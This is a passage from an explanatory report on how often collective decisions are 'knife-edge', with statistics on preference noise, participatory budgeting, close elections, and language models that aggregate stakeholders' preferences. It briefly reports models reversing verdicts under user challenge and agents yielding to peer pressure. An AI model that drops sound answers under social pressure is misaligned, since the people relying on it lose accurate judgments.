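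Disagreement between the two judges was more informative. Where they initially chose different answers, 75 per cent of verdicts later reversed under challenge, compared with 43 per cent where they agreed. They disagreed on only 17 pairs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A user's challenge also differs from a neutral rewording because it may contain an argument the model should consider.

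### Changing the preferences themselves

None of these experiments included the fourth step of the test, which changes an explicit profile slightly and keeps everything else the same. Shimao and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept the content fixed. Boresta and colleagues changed a relevant input, the clinic's circumstances, but the agents invented the preferences. The studies of moral verdicts and model judges involved no stakehol ​der preferences to combine.

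Varying the preferences matters because a system that ignores them, like the rule that always chooses A, passes any test of stability. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes treating an AI system's overall behaviour as a voting rule and checking it against the standards of social choice theory. One standard is anonymity, which requires equal treatment of all stakeholders. A system that ignores everyone's input meets this standard, so the paper also looks for standards under which each person's input can affect the outcome.

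The closest evidence on gradual changes in preferences comes from research on peer pressure. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) varied the share of an agent's peers who disagreed with its position on green energy. The share at which the agent changed its position half the time ranged from 60 to 86 per cent, and the agent was most resistant when asked about its intentions. A majority rule would switch at just over 50 per cent. But the agent was deciding whether to change its own mind and had no duty to represent its peers, so the higher threshold doesn't show that it would count their votes wrongly.

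Waterschoot et al. and Du gave models many different profiles, but comparing unrelated profiles can't show how a model responds when one person's rating changes by a point. It is therefore still unclear whether language models' decisions flip mainly when the choice is close under an explicit rule. Testing this would not require a large experiment. With 100 profiles, 11 versions of each (the original, five rewordings and five changes of preference) and 20 runs of every version, it would take 22,000 responses, slightly more than the 18,000 in the main part of Du's audit.

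## What share of decisions is knife-edge

The knife-edge share is the proportion of decisions in a set that a change in stakeholder input of a stated size can flip. A sensible starting size is the noise floor, which is how much stakeholders' answers vary when they answer the same question again. A city may want to know this share for its annual budget votes, as may a company whose assistant makes decisions for thousands of groups.

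### Measuring the noise floor

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life the transplant would add and the time already spent on the waiting list. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients and the features each time so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats.

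Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three of the five sessions. The results cover these 404. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days.

Participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were more consistent when one patient had the advantage on nearly every feature. In one such comparison, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second ten, but the second had the advantage on the other seven features. Answers varied more when the advantages were evenly divided between the patients.

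A rate of 20 per cent is higher than it sounds, because someone who departs from their usual answer that often will give different answers 32 per cent of the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Even random answers would produce a fairly low rate, because the researchers worked out each person's usual answer from the same responses. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would appear to depart from their usual answer only 34 per cent of the time.

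The true noise floor may be even higher, since people who return for three or more sessions are probably more careful than those who drop out. But the participants were members of the public judging hypothetical cases, and doctors or patients deciding real cases might be more consistent.

Participants also changed their answers more often when they found a comparison hard and when they disagreed more with one another about it. Keswani and colleagues say that an earlier study by Boerstler and co-authors, with fewer than 50 participants, also linked disagreement within a group to inconsistency within a person. Since a group disagrees most when it is evenly split, people's answers are probably noisiest in the closest decisions. If so, a test that applies the average noise to every case would underestimate the knife-edge share.

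Some of the variation may reflect people changing their minds. To test this, the researchers fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and measured how well that person's models agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak, at −0.12. (The paper calls the correlation positive, but the value it reports is negative, and its conclusion fits a negative correlation.) Models fitted to 60 answers are imprecise, so they would disagree somewhat even if nobody's preferences had changed. But that imprecision shouldn't grow with time, so the decline is weak evidence that some preferences did change.

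People also differed in how they were inconsistent. When the researchers split participants at the median of each measure, 153 were relatively unstable in both their answers and their fitted models, and the weights they gave to features shifted considerably. Another 55 gave unstable answers but had fairly stable models, which looks more like noise around settled preferences.

The purpose of the test determines whether the perturbation should include changes of mind. Only momentary noise matters if an organiser wants to know whether the ballots captured what people wanted that day, but changes of mind also matter if the decision has to last for years. Repeating some questions within a session and again some days later would help separate momentary noise from changes of mind.

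The same check works for the annotators who compare chatbot answers to train reward models. An organiser can repeat some pairs without saying so and count how often each annotator reverses a choice. Agreement between annotators doesn't measure this, because two people can disagree about everything while each is perfectly consistent.

The organiser can ask for each rating twice and calculate the standard deviation of the changes. If the two errors are independent and equally large, dividing this figure by √2 gives the standard deviation of the error in a single rating. In the running example, changes with a standard deviation of 1.4 points would imply an error of about 1 point per rating, the size that gave A's win a flip probability of 38 per cent. Asking twice doesn't reveal shared errors, though, because people misled by the same description will probably make the same mistake both times.

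### Estimating the share

Once the noise floor is known, an organiser can estimate the share in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the decisions of interest.
2. Fix the aggregation rule and the kind and size of noise.
3. Perturb each profile many times, apply the rule each time, and record how often the decision flips.
4. Count a case as knife-edge if its flip probability exceeds a stated cutoff, such as 5 per cent.
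5. Report the share of such cases with an interval, and repeat the test at other noise levels to get a curve.

Suppose 34 of 200 cases exceed the cutoff, a share of 17 per cent. Another sample of 200 would probably give a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval indicates by how much. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions. With p for the observed share, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are

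(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For these 200 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 12.4 to 22.8 per cent. With 800 cases and the same share, it would be about half as wide, from 14.6 to 19.8 per cent. The formula also gives sensible results for rare events. If none of the 200 cases were knife-edge, the simplest textbook interval would have zero width, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 0 to 1.9 per cent.

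The number n must be the number of cases, not the number of perturbed profiles. If the organiser perturbs each of the 200 profiles 1,000 times and treats the 200,000 results as independent cases, the interval around 17 per cent shrinks to about a third of a percentage point. More perturbations give a more precise flip probability for each sampled decision but no information about decisions outside the sample. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions* draws the same distinction when it attaches Wilson intervals to results from simulated redraws.

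Each decision still needs enough perturbations to put it on the correct side of the cutoff. If a decision has a true flip probability of 3 per cent, its measured flip rate will exceed a 5 per cent cutoff about 8 per cent of the time with 100 perturbations, but almost never with 1,000.

The choice of cutoff can completely change the share of decisions counted as knife-edge. Suppose every decision in one set has a flip probability of 10 per cent, while in a second set a fifth of the decisions have a flip probability of 50 per cent and the rest never flip. The average is 10 per cent in both sets. With a cutoff of 5 per cent, the knife-edge share is 100 per cent in the first set and 20 per cent in the second. Raising the cutoff to 20 per cent reduces the first set's share to zero but leaves the second's unchanged.

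### How the share follows from the gaps

For averages of ratings, a worst-case share requires no simulation. As shown earlier, errors of up to e points by everyone on each option can flip a decision if the gap between the averages is below 2e. If F(x) is the proportion of cases with a gap below x, then

knife-edge share = F(2e)

Suppose the gaps between average scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 points. If everyone's scores are off by 0.1, decisions with gaps below 0.2 can flip, which is 10 per cent of cases. If the scores are off by 0.5, decisions with gaps below 1 can flip, which is half of cases.

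Other distributions of gaps over the same range give very different results. In the third column below, the frequency of gaps falls steadily to zero at 2 points, and in the last it rises steadily from zero:

| Error by everyone | Gaps spread evenly | Small gaps more common | Large gaps more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 44% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 25% |

The average gap doubles from 0.67 points in the third column to 1.33 in the last, but at an error of 0.1 the share of knife-edge decisions falls from 19 to 1 per cent. At low noise, the share depends almost entirely on how many gaps are close to zero, which is hard to infer from the average gap.

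The number of options also matters, because the top two scores tend to be closer together when there are more options. If each option's average score were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, an error of 0.1 could flip 4 per cent of decisions between two options, 6 per cent between three, and 18 per cent between ten. Real scores aren't this random, but a test set with ten options per case will usually contain more close decisions than one with two.

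If rating errors are random and independent, the share of knife-edge decisions also depends on the number of stakeholders. Suppose there are two options, the gaps are again spread evenly from 0 to 2 points, and each rating has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. In groups of five, decisions with a gap below 1.04 points have a flip probability above 5 per cent, so 52 per cent of decisions are knife-edge at that cutoff. In groups of 500, the limit is 0.104 points and the share is 5 per cent, assuming the gaps have the same spread as in small groups. As explained earlier, a larger group is no safer if votes are random and evenly split.

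### City budgets

The most direct evidence on real decisions comes from participatory budgeting. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) tested 460 elections from Pabulib, a public collection of participatory budgeting data. In each election, voters approved some of the proposed projects, each of which had a cost. The sample included every approval election available in April 2023, except those for which one of the rules took more than two minutes to compute.

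The study compared four rules. The simplest, which many cities use, goes through the projects from most to fewest approvals and funds each one that still fits the budget. The second does the same but orders projects by approvals per unit of cost. The other two aim for proportional representation by giving voters virtual money to spend on projects they approve. Under Phragmén's rule, voters receive the money gradually, and a project is funded as soon as its supporters can jointly afford it. Under the Method of Equal Shares, each voter gets an equal share of the budget at the start.

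The noise worked on one voter and one project at a time. With a probability equal to the noise level, the researchers discarded the voter's recorded answer and drew a new one at random, in a way meant to keep the expected number of approvals on each ballot the same. (The paper prints the chance of a new approval as one divided by the number of projects the voter had approved. To keep the expected number constant, it should be the share of all projects that the voter had approved.) They generated 100 noisy versions of each vote at every noise level from 1 to 25 per cent. The next table gives the percentage of the 460 votes in which the set of funded projects changed in most of the noisy versions at or below the stated level:

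| Rule | Noise up to 5% | Up to 10% | Up to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals first | 4% (17) | 7% (34) | 17% (77) |
| Most approvals per cost first | 9% (41) | 15% (67) | 28% (128) |
| Phragmén | 10% (47) | 19% (86) | 33% (151) |
| Equal Shares | 16% (75) | 26% (121) | 41% (187) |

Under every rule, most outcomes therefore stayed the same even at the highest noise level. But under Equal Shares, the outcomes of 24 votes changed in most trials with only 1 per cent noise.

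The kidney study offers a rough guide to which column is most realistic. People in that study departed from their usual answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time. By comparison, at a noise level of 25 per cent, a voter who approves five of 20 projects drops 19 per cent of her approvals on average, rather than 25, because a quarter of the redrawn answers are approvals again. She drops 7.5 per cent at a noise level of 10 per cent, and just under 4 per cent at 5 per cent. This suggests that the last two columns are closer to a plausible noise floor than the first, although choosing between two patients is a different task from approving projects.

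The rules differ because they use approvals differently. Under the two simpler rules, noise can change the outcome only by changing the order of the projects, and usually only a few changes in the order would affect what gets funded. Under the proportional rules, an extra approval can also change how much each supporter pays for a project and how much money they have left for others, so one change can lead to several more.

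A 2019 vote in Wrzeciono Młociny, a part of Warsaw, shows how fragile even the simplest rule can be. One expensive project had 268 approvals but was not funded because more popular projects had used up too much of the budget. Four of them were only slightly ahead, with 269, 270, 271 and 274 approvals. If the expensive project overtook any one of these, it won funding, and a cheaper project with 209 approvals usually lost its funding. Whether the cheaper project was funded therefore depended mainly on small differences among projects well ahead of it. At a noise level of 1 per cent, which altered about 102 answers, it kept its funding in only 47.5 per cent of trials.

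These interactions also make exact calculation difficult. Under the simplest rule, determining whether a given number of changed approvals could get a particular project funded is NP-hard even with a single voter, because it requires finding a combination of projects that leaves exactly enough money. The researchers therefore estimated the probabilities by sampling.

The table counts a vote as changed if even one project is replaced, so its shares are much higher than they would be if it counted individual projects. Across all 460 votes, more than 95 per cent of funded projects kept their funding on average, under every rule and noise level. If a city funds 20 projects and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing its place, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them will. The share of changed outcomes is useful to a mayor who wants to know whether the whole programme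 would survive a recount, but a resident who proposed a playground needs the flip probability for that playground.

The knife-edge label also covers different kinds of closeness. In some cases, a winning project's chance of funding dropped to about 50 per cent and stayed there as noise increased, so Boehmer and colleagues regard it as effectively tied with a rival. In others, the chance kept falling, which suggests the project won by luck. Some projects lost support at low noise levels and regained it at higher ones.

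### Elections decided by one vote

More data exist for single-winner elections, but they measure a much smaller perturbation, a single vote. In their 2022 study of election winners, Boehmer and colleagues cite a finding by Mulligan and Hunter that one in every 15,000 voters in US state elections casts a decisive vote. This share of voters can be converted to a share of elections. Every voter is decisive in a tie, but when a candidate wins by one vote, only her supporters are, about half the electorate. If all elections were the same size, between one in 15,000 and one in 7,500 would therefore have been tied or won by one vote. The true share is probably higher, because small elections are more likely to be that close and contain fewer voters.

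The same study mentions a Wikipedia list of 313 political elections decided by less than 0.1 per cent of voters. The list shows that such elections happen, but not how often, because it doesn't count elections that were not close.

Theory can't supply the missing frequency, because the answer depends too much on assumptions about voters. If 10,001 people each tossed a fair coin to choose between two candidates, about one election in 63 would have a margin of one vote. If each person instead had a 52 per cent chance of choosing the first candidate, the frequency would drop to about one in 190,000.

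Close results are much more common when there are few votes. About 9 per cent of the Polish town council elections described earlier ended in a tie for the most seats. The voters in these elections were the town's constituencies, and each town had only 15, 21 or 23 of them. In Ozorków, which had 15, the leading party won by one seat, and four of the 87 possible swaps of neighbouring parties would have ended its lead.

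Counting only one-vote results also understates the knife-edge share in large elections, because realistic changes in the input affect more than one ballot. In the earlier example with 10,000 voters, misrecording 1 per cent of the votes typically shifts the lead by about 20. If small margins are all about equally likely, leads of 20 votes or fewer are at least ten times as common as leads of one vote or none.

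### Why the percentages can't be pooled

It is tempting to average these results into a general estimate of how often collective decisions are knife-edge. The next table shows why the average would have no clear meaning:

| Cases | Perturbation | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| City budgets, most approvals first | Up to 10% of answers redrawn | Any funded project changes in most trials | 7% of votes |
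| City budgets, Equal Shares | Up to 10% of answers redrawn | Any funded project changes in most trials | 26% of votes |
| Polish councils, excluding ties | Parties swapped within constituencies, at less than half the maximum noise | Leading party loses its lead in most trials | 8% of elections |
| US state elections | One changed vote | The vote was decisive | 1 in 15,000 voters |

The first two rows use the same ballots and the same noise, but the second share is more than three times the first because the rule is different. The third row uses much stronger noise, and each of its voters is a whole constituency. The last row uses the smallest possible perturbation and doesn't count decisions. The Formula 1 results can't be added either, because all a racing season has in common with a committee's decision is that both combine rankings.

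The measured share of knife-edge decisions can depend as much on how researchers select cases as on the voting rule. The budgeting study also analysed a subset of 257 votes, chosen because the outcome was fragile under at least one of the four rules at noise levels up to 25 per cent. This selection was reasonable for studying close decisions in detail, but treating the subset as a typical sample would raise the estimated knife-edge share from 17 to 30 per cent under the simplest rule and from 41 to 73 per cent under Equal Shares.

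Test sets built from conflicts have the same problem. In Du's audit, the sum and maximin rules conflict in 60 per cent of each experiment's 1,000 profiles only because Du chose that proportion.

If the natural frequency of conflicts is known, reweighting can correct for a test set that contains too many of them. Suppose 40 per cent of conflict cases are knife-edge and only 5 per cent of other cases are. In a test set with 60 per cent conflict cases, the knife-edge share is 26 per cent (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 5). If only 10 per cent of real requests involve a conflict, the share among real requests is 8.5 per cent (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5). Without the natural frequency, the organiser can report a share for each type of case but not an overall share for real requests.

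### Language models that combine preferences

No one seems to have published the share of decisions that are knife-edge when language models combine stakeholders' preferences. The closest measurement comes from Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026), in *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*. They used language models to turn restaurant reviews into ratings, then chose the restaurant with the highest average. They studied two decisions, one among four restaurants in London (474 reviews by 132 people) and one among twelve in Madrid (600 reviews by 599 people). Each model labelled every review ten times on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

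The researchers then tested two sources of instability. They redrew each model's answers at random from the ten it had given, and separately redrew the participants, so that some people's reviews counted more than once and others dropped out. The table shows how often the original winner stayed first, or tied for first, across the individual models:

| What the researchers redrew | London | Madrid |
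|---|---|---|
| Each model's answers | 86–100% | 89–100% |
| Participants | 47–81% | 56–90% |
| Participants, using their own star ratings | 55% | 86% |

The choice of participants mattered far more than variation between runs of a model. With ten runs per review, the models added at most 4.3 per cent as much variance to the winner's lead as the choice of participants did. Reviewers' own star ratings also produced fragile winners (last row), so the models weren't the main reason for the instability. In London, the leads were only 0.02 to 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

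At a cutoff of 5 per cent, both decisions are knife-edge under every model when the participants are redrawn. But two cases out of two give a Wilson interval from 34 to 100 per cent, which is too wide to be useful. Redrawing participants also changes the input much more than a noise-floor test would. Each redraw leaves out about 37 per cent of the participants on average, and it tests whether a different sample of similar people would choose the same restaurant, not whether the same people would answer differently. The models also only interpreted the reviews, and a formula combined their interpretations.

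The studies in the previous section report flip rates for models that make the final choice, but none for small changes in stakeholders' preferences. *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) comes closer, because its model chooses between answers from several disagreeing agents. After the model chose an answer, the researchers showed it that answer once and the strongest competing answer twice. The model then abandoned 59.8 per cent of its incorrect choices and 19.1 per cent of its correct ones.

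Those percentages don't measure the share of decisions that are knife-edge either. The questions had right answers, so the inputs weren't preferences. The model had to choose only when the agents disagreed, which excludes the easiest cases. The overall flip rate also depends on how often the first choice is correct. It would be 27 per cent if 80 per cent of first choices were correct, and 39 per cent if only half were.

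The procedure for measuring the share must be adapted for a language model, because the model can change its decision without any perturbation. When Du repeated an identical prompt, the outcome changed in 8.0 per cent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.0 per cent for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. These were all conflict cases, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use. But a case in which the model's choice differs between identical runs 10 per cent of the time would exceed a 5 per cent cutoff even if nobody's preferences had changed. The measurement therefore needs the repeated runs described in the previous section, both before and after the perturbation. If the stakeholders have agreed on an explicit rule, a program can calculate the knife-edge share under that rule, and the model's instability can be measured separately.

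## What a knife-edge result means for relying on one output

Suppose the five stakeholders in the running example ask an assistant to add up their ratings, and it recommends A. The sum is correct, and the assistant gives the same answer every time. The group may still have a reason not to rely on it, because A leads by only one point. The argument has three steps:

1. Changes no larger than the error in the stakeholders' answers can flip the decision.
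2. The answers therefore don't clearly favour the winner over its closest rival.
3. So the assistant shouldn't present the winner as what the stakeholders chose.

### Whether the answers favour the winner

The second step follows only if random errors are reasonably likely to flip the decision, or if there is reason to suspect an error that many people share. In the earlier group of 500, tiny errors could erase A's lead in the worst case, but random errors would almost never do so, and the answers clearly favour A. In the group of five, the flip probability is 38 per cent if ratings are typically off by one point, which is high enough.

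Even then, A is the best estimate, since it has a 62 per cent chance of being ahead. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) similarly prove that if a funder ranking grant proposals knows how errors arise and how likely each possibility is, some fixed choice does at least as well on average as any lottery. A lottery's expected benefit is an average of its options' expected benefits, so it can't exceed that of the best option.

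This is a good reason to choose A if the group has to decide immediately, but it doesn't show that the group should be confident in A, and it leaves out the possibility of waiting. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) treats statistical significance as a choice between recommending a policy now and deferring until more evidence arrives. It proposes reporting an abstention value (A-value), the cost of deferring at which the two choices are equally good. Calculating the A-value requires only an estimate and its standard error. An organiser with many close decisions could check the ones with the highest A-values first.

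To estimate the amounts in the running example more simply, suppose the errors are the same size as before and the group knows nothing else about the true ratings. Choosing A loses nothing if A is really ahead, and loses B's true lead if B is. The expected loss is 0.82 points, summed over all five people, so perfect information would be worth that much. Asking everyone again, with errors of the same size, is worth only 0.48 points. If they are choosing a restaurant, the time wasted on a second round of questions may well matter more to them than half a rating point, and they should accept A. If a rating point represents a serious difference in someone's medical care, they should ask again.

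(Epanomeritakis and Viviano make no assumption about what the group knew beforehand. They minimise the largest possible shortfall instead of the average one, so their method would give a different figure.)

### Whether the stakeholders chose the winner

It is consistent to accept narrow results in elections and expect more from an assistant, because an election winner's authority doesn't depend on a clear preference among voters. A candidate who wins by one vote takes office, and few people would deny that the voters chose her. Her authority comes from a procedure in which voters know the rule in advance, officials publish the count, and the loser can often request a recount. An election also has to fill a post by a certain date, and the losing side can try again at the next one.

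An automated decision can have the same kind of authority. If the five stakeholders agreed in advance to add up their ratings and can check the sums, A is the group's decision even if B might really be slightly ahead. The decision lacks this authority if the assistant chose the rule itself, as the models in Du's audit often did, or if the group sees only "I recommend A".

The argument's conclusion is therefore too broad. An assistant can present A as the result of an agreed procedure, but not as evidence that the group clearly prefers A. This matters to S3, who rated A only 2. Someone told only that the group prefers A has little reason to object, but may ask to check the ratings if told that A leads by 31 points to 30.

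### What a flip costs

A wrong choice between A and B may seem harmless because the options are so close. When a rule adds up ratings, the total loss from choosing the runner-up is exactly the gap, which is one point here. The individual changes are larger:

| Stakeholder | Rating of A | Rating of B | Change if B replaces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| S2 | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| S3 | 2 | 7 | +5 |
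| S4 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| S5 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Sum | 31 | 30 | −1 |

If the group cares only about total satisfaction, the objection is right, and the choice is worth little effort. But S1 and S2 would each lose three points and S3 would gain five, so the choice matters a good deal to them.

The objection also doesn't apply to rules that ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose two people rate X at 6 and Y at 5, and a third rates X at 0 and Y at 10. X wins under plurality by one vote, although Y's total rating is 20 and X's is 12.

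When two options have close totals, always choosing the higher one can also put the same person at a disadvantage every time. If the group faces ten decisions with the same ratings and always chooses A, the group's total is ten points higher than if it always chose B, but S3's total is 50 points lower. Compared with always choosing A, alternating between A and B would lower the group's total by five points and raise S3's by 25.

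### Knife-edge cases in evaluations

Close decisions also distort tests of automated systems. Suppose a test has 200 cases, each with a reference answer, and 34 of them (17 per cent, as in the earlier example) are knife-edge. A sound system matches the reference answer in all 166 other cases but in only half of the knife-edge ones, so it scores 183 out of 200, or 91.5 per cent. The missing 8.5 per cent looks like error, although the system has made no mistakes.

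This can happen only if the system and the reference answer rely on separate evidence about what people want. For example, the reference might come from ratings, while the system reads the same people's written comments. If both apply the same rule to the same ratings, they should reach the same answer, and a system that chooses B when A leads 31 to 30 has made an error.

It is also pessimistic to assume that a system would match only half of the 34 knife-edge cases. If the test counts every case with a flip probability above 5 per cent as knife-edge, many of these cases will not be evenly balanced. A system that matched 80 per cent of the 34 would score 96.6 per cent.

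Chance in the knife-edge cases can put a worse system ahead of a better one. Suppose two systems each match the knife-edge answers half the time, independently. One makes no errors in the clear cases, and the other gets 2 per cent of them wrong. The worse system will still score higher about one time in five. A system can also score well above 91.5 per cent without being better, if it has learned whatever quirk settled the close cases in the reference answers, such as favouring the option listed first.

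The evaluator can avoid most of this by reporting separate scores for clear and knife-edge cases. In the knife-edge cases, either of the close options can count as correct, so in the running example a system could choose A or B, but C would still be wrong. The evaluator should identify these cases before seeing any system's output, since otherwise a developer could dismiss errors as close calls.

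### Matching the response to the cause

The right response to a knife-edge result depends on why the decision could flip:

| Why the decision could flip | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| People's answers vary when they answer again | Ask again, or report the flip probability |
| A misleading description affected everyone | Correct the description and ask again |
| Some preferences are missing | Ask further questions until the winner is certain |
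| Acceptable rules choose different options | Have the stakeholders choose a rule |
| The model's choice varies with the run or the wording | Apply an explicit rule in code, or combine several model votes |
| The options really are almost level | Return a shortlist or hold a lottery |

Several causes can be present at once. For example, a model's choice may vary between runs because the options are nearly tied. Making the model consistent would then hide the near-tie without resolving it.

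### Reporting how close the result was

The easiest response is to publish the gap and the flip probability along with the decision. In the running example, the assistant could report that A leads B by 31 points to 30 and that, if ratings are typically off by about a point, there is a 38 per cent chance that B is really ahead.

In their study of city budgets, Boehmer and colleagues recommend a robustness analysis after every participatory budgeting vote. The analysis would show residents how close their projects came to being funded or rejected, and the city could consider funding those that narrowly missed out. In one vote, projects with 555 and 458 approvals received funding, while projects with 554 and 457 did not. With a little noise, all four had about a 50 per cent chance of funding, and this held as the noise increased, so they were effectively tied. The city could choose among them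 on other grounds, such as how well they fit together, or fund all four. Funding all four would roughly double the cost, from 15,600 to 30,600 in the local currency.

Reporting a flip probability also has drawbacks. The organiser has to measure the noise floor, and the figure can look more precise than it is because it leaves out shared errors. Publishing a near-tie also encourages the losing side to reopen the decision. It helps if the group agrees in advance how high the flip probability must be to justify reviewing the decision.

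### Returning a shortlist

An assistant can also name every option still in contention and leave the choice to people. Wang and colleagues built such a system, called Conformal Social Choice, on top of their debating language models. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that learns from questions with known answers how many options to keep:

1. The models debate each of these questions, and the system averages the probabilities they give to each option.
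2. For every question, it records the average probability of the correct answer.
3. It sets a threshold that the correct answer reached in about 95 per cent of the questions.
4. For a new question, it keeps every option whose average probability reaches the threshold.

If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person receives the shortlist, and if none do, a person reviews the whole case. The shortlist contains the correct answer at least 95 per cent of the time on average, as long as the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones and the organiser fixes the number of debate rounds in advance. That average covers shortlists of every length, so an option left on its own may be correct less often.

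Wang and colleagues tested the system with three models on 4,158 ten-option exam questions in eight subjects. After the last round, all three models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions. The system returned more than one option for 81.9 per cent of these, but also for 31.9 per cent of the 3,434 questions on which the models agreed on the right answer. So when the models agreed but the system returned more than one option, their answer was wrong about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent when it returned only one.

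Performance varied widely by subject. In mathematics, an option needed an average probability of at least 26 per cent to stay on the list after the last round. In law, 0.3 per cent was enough, so the list kept about seven of the ten options on average. When the system could act as soon as any round left a single option, it acted on 98.2 per cent of the mathematics questions and only 6.2 per cent of the law questions. Its flags in law were hardly informative, because they covered 97.5 per cent of the wrong unanimous answers and 95.9 per cent of the right ones. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4 per cent of the wrong unanimous answers.

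A much simpler rule, acting only when the leading option had an average probability of at least 95 per cent, did about as well overall. It would have flagged 79.4 per cent of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8 per cent of the right ones. The conformal method's main advantages are its guarantee and its shortlist.

These questions had right answers, but preferences may not, so an organiser could instead calibrate the method on many groups that answered twice, treating the second-round winner as the correct answer. In at least 95 per cent of similar groups, the shortlist would then contain the option that would win if people answered again. For a single group with an explicit rule, it is easier to shortlist every option that random error would put first more than, say, 5 per cent of the time. In the running example, that leaves A and B.

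Whoever receives the shortlist has the final say. If the assistant sends it to one manager, that person's choice replaces a close vote among five people. Sending it back to all five takes more time but lets them discuss questions the ratings can't settle, such as whether S3's strong dislike of A should rule A out.

### Asking the stakeholders more questions

When preferences are missing, the organiser can keep asking voters until the winner is certain. Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, study how to do this with few questions. Each question asks one voter for her next favourite option. Their main method asks everyone for a first choice, then a second, and so on. After each round, it calculates the highest and lowest score each option could still reach, rules out options that can no longer win, and stops questioning voters who have already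 ranked all the options still in contention.

Suppose 101 voters use Borda to choose among 20 options. Fifty of them rank a first and b second, fifty rank b first and a second, and the last voter puts a second to last and b last. After two rounds, only a and b can still win, and 100 voters have already ranked both, so the method needs 17 more answers from the last voter. That makes 219 questions in total, compared with 1,919 if it kept asking everyone.

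Shah and Yu measure a method by its competitive ratio. This is the number of questions the method asks divided by the smallest number that would have been enough in hindsight, taken in the worst case. Under plurality, the best possible ratio is 2, and asking everyone for their first choice achieves it. In the running example, asking S1, S2 and S4 would be enough to prove that A wins, but nobody knows in advance to ask those three.

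Under Borda, no method can guarantee a ratio below 3. Another of Shah and Yu's methods guarantees a ratio of at most 20 times the square root of the number of options, which improves on the guarantee for collecting complete rankings only when there are more than 400 options. Under Copeland, and under any other rule that always elects an option that beats every rival head to head, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of options. A close contest between two options can depend on a few voters who rank both near the bottom, and the organiser doesn't know who they are. Real preferences are usually easier, and on more than 7,000 real sets of rankings, Shah and Yu's main method typically asked about twice the minimum number of questions.

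The method assumes that every answer is exact, so a winner can be certain under that assumption and still be knife-edge. In the example with 101 voters, a wins by one point, and any voter who swapped a and b by mistake could have changed the result. Stopping early can also hide how close the decision was. An organiser who worries about errors should keep collecting answers until the leader would still win if a few of them were wrong.

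If the problem is noise, the organiser has to ask people the same questions again and average their answers, which reduces the noise slowly. If A's lead in the running example stayed at one point, each person would have to rate the options about 27 times to bring the flip probability down to 5 per cent. The errors would also have to be independent each time, but people who remember their earlier answers would repeat them. For a gap this small, a shortlist or a lottery is more realistic.

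### Collecting more model votes

If a model's choice varies between runs, the organiser can run it several times and take the most common answer. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) shows when the organiser can safely stop early. If A leads B by nine votes to three after 12 of 16 planned runs, the last four can't change the winner. In general, the organiser can stop once the leading option is ahead of every rival by more votes than there are runs left, or by the same number if it would win a tie.

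In tests with 16 runs, stopping once the remaining runs could not overturn the lead saved 28 to 30 per cent of the runs without changing any final answer. The saving is smallest when the vote is close. If m is the difference between the probabilities of the two most common answers, the lead after N runs is about mN. If the budget is B runs, the lead reaches the number of runs left, B − N, when N = B/(1 + m). When the budget is large, a model that divides its answers 90 to 10 needs 56 per cent of the runs, while one that divides them 52 to 48 needs 96 per cent.

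Stopping early preserves wrong answers as well as right ones, and more votes don't necessarily correct them. Extra votes show more reliably which answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. Li and Li analysed published answers by a version of Llama 3 to a set of mathematics problems. As the number of runs rose from 16 to 1,024, the share of problems that at least one run answered correctly rose from 80 to 95 per cent, but the share for which the most common answer was correct stayed at about 60 per cent.

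Varying the prompt can help when the model keeps making the same error. In a task of sorting 16 words, Li and Li shuffled the words before each run. Individual answers were no more accurate, but the most common answer was correct 78.5 per cent of the time, up from 57.4 per cent, because the wrong answers coincided less often. On a fresh set of exam questions, shuffling made no clear difference. When a model combines preferences, the organiser could similarly shuffle the stakeholders and options before each run, so that a bias towards whichever option comes first doesn't always favour the same one.

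None of this makes the human input more certain. Suppose a model that receives the ratings in the running example chooses A 70 per cent of the time. The majority of 15 runs will choose A 95 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 runs almost always will. But every run uses the same 15 ratings, so more runs reduce only the effect of the model's randomness, and the chance that B is really ahead is still 38 per cent. Unanimous runs could even mislead the group, because they look like strong support for A.

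### Choosing by lottery

If the leading options really are almost level, the group can draw lots. Several research funders do this for grant proposals of similar quality, starting with New Zealand's Health Research Council in 2013. They do it partly to save panels from long arguments over tiny differences in scores.

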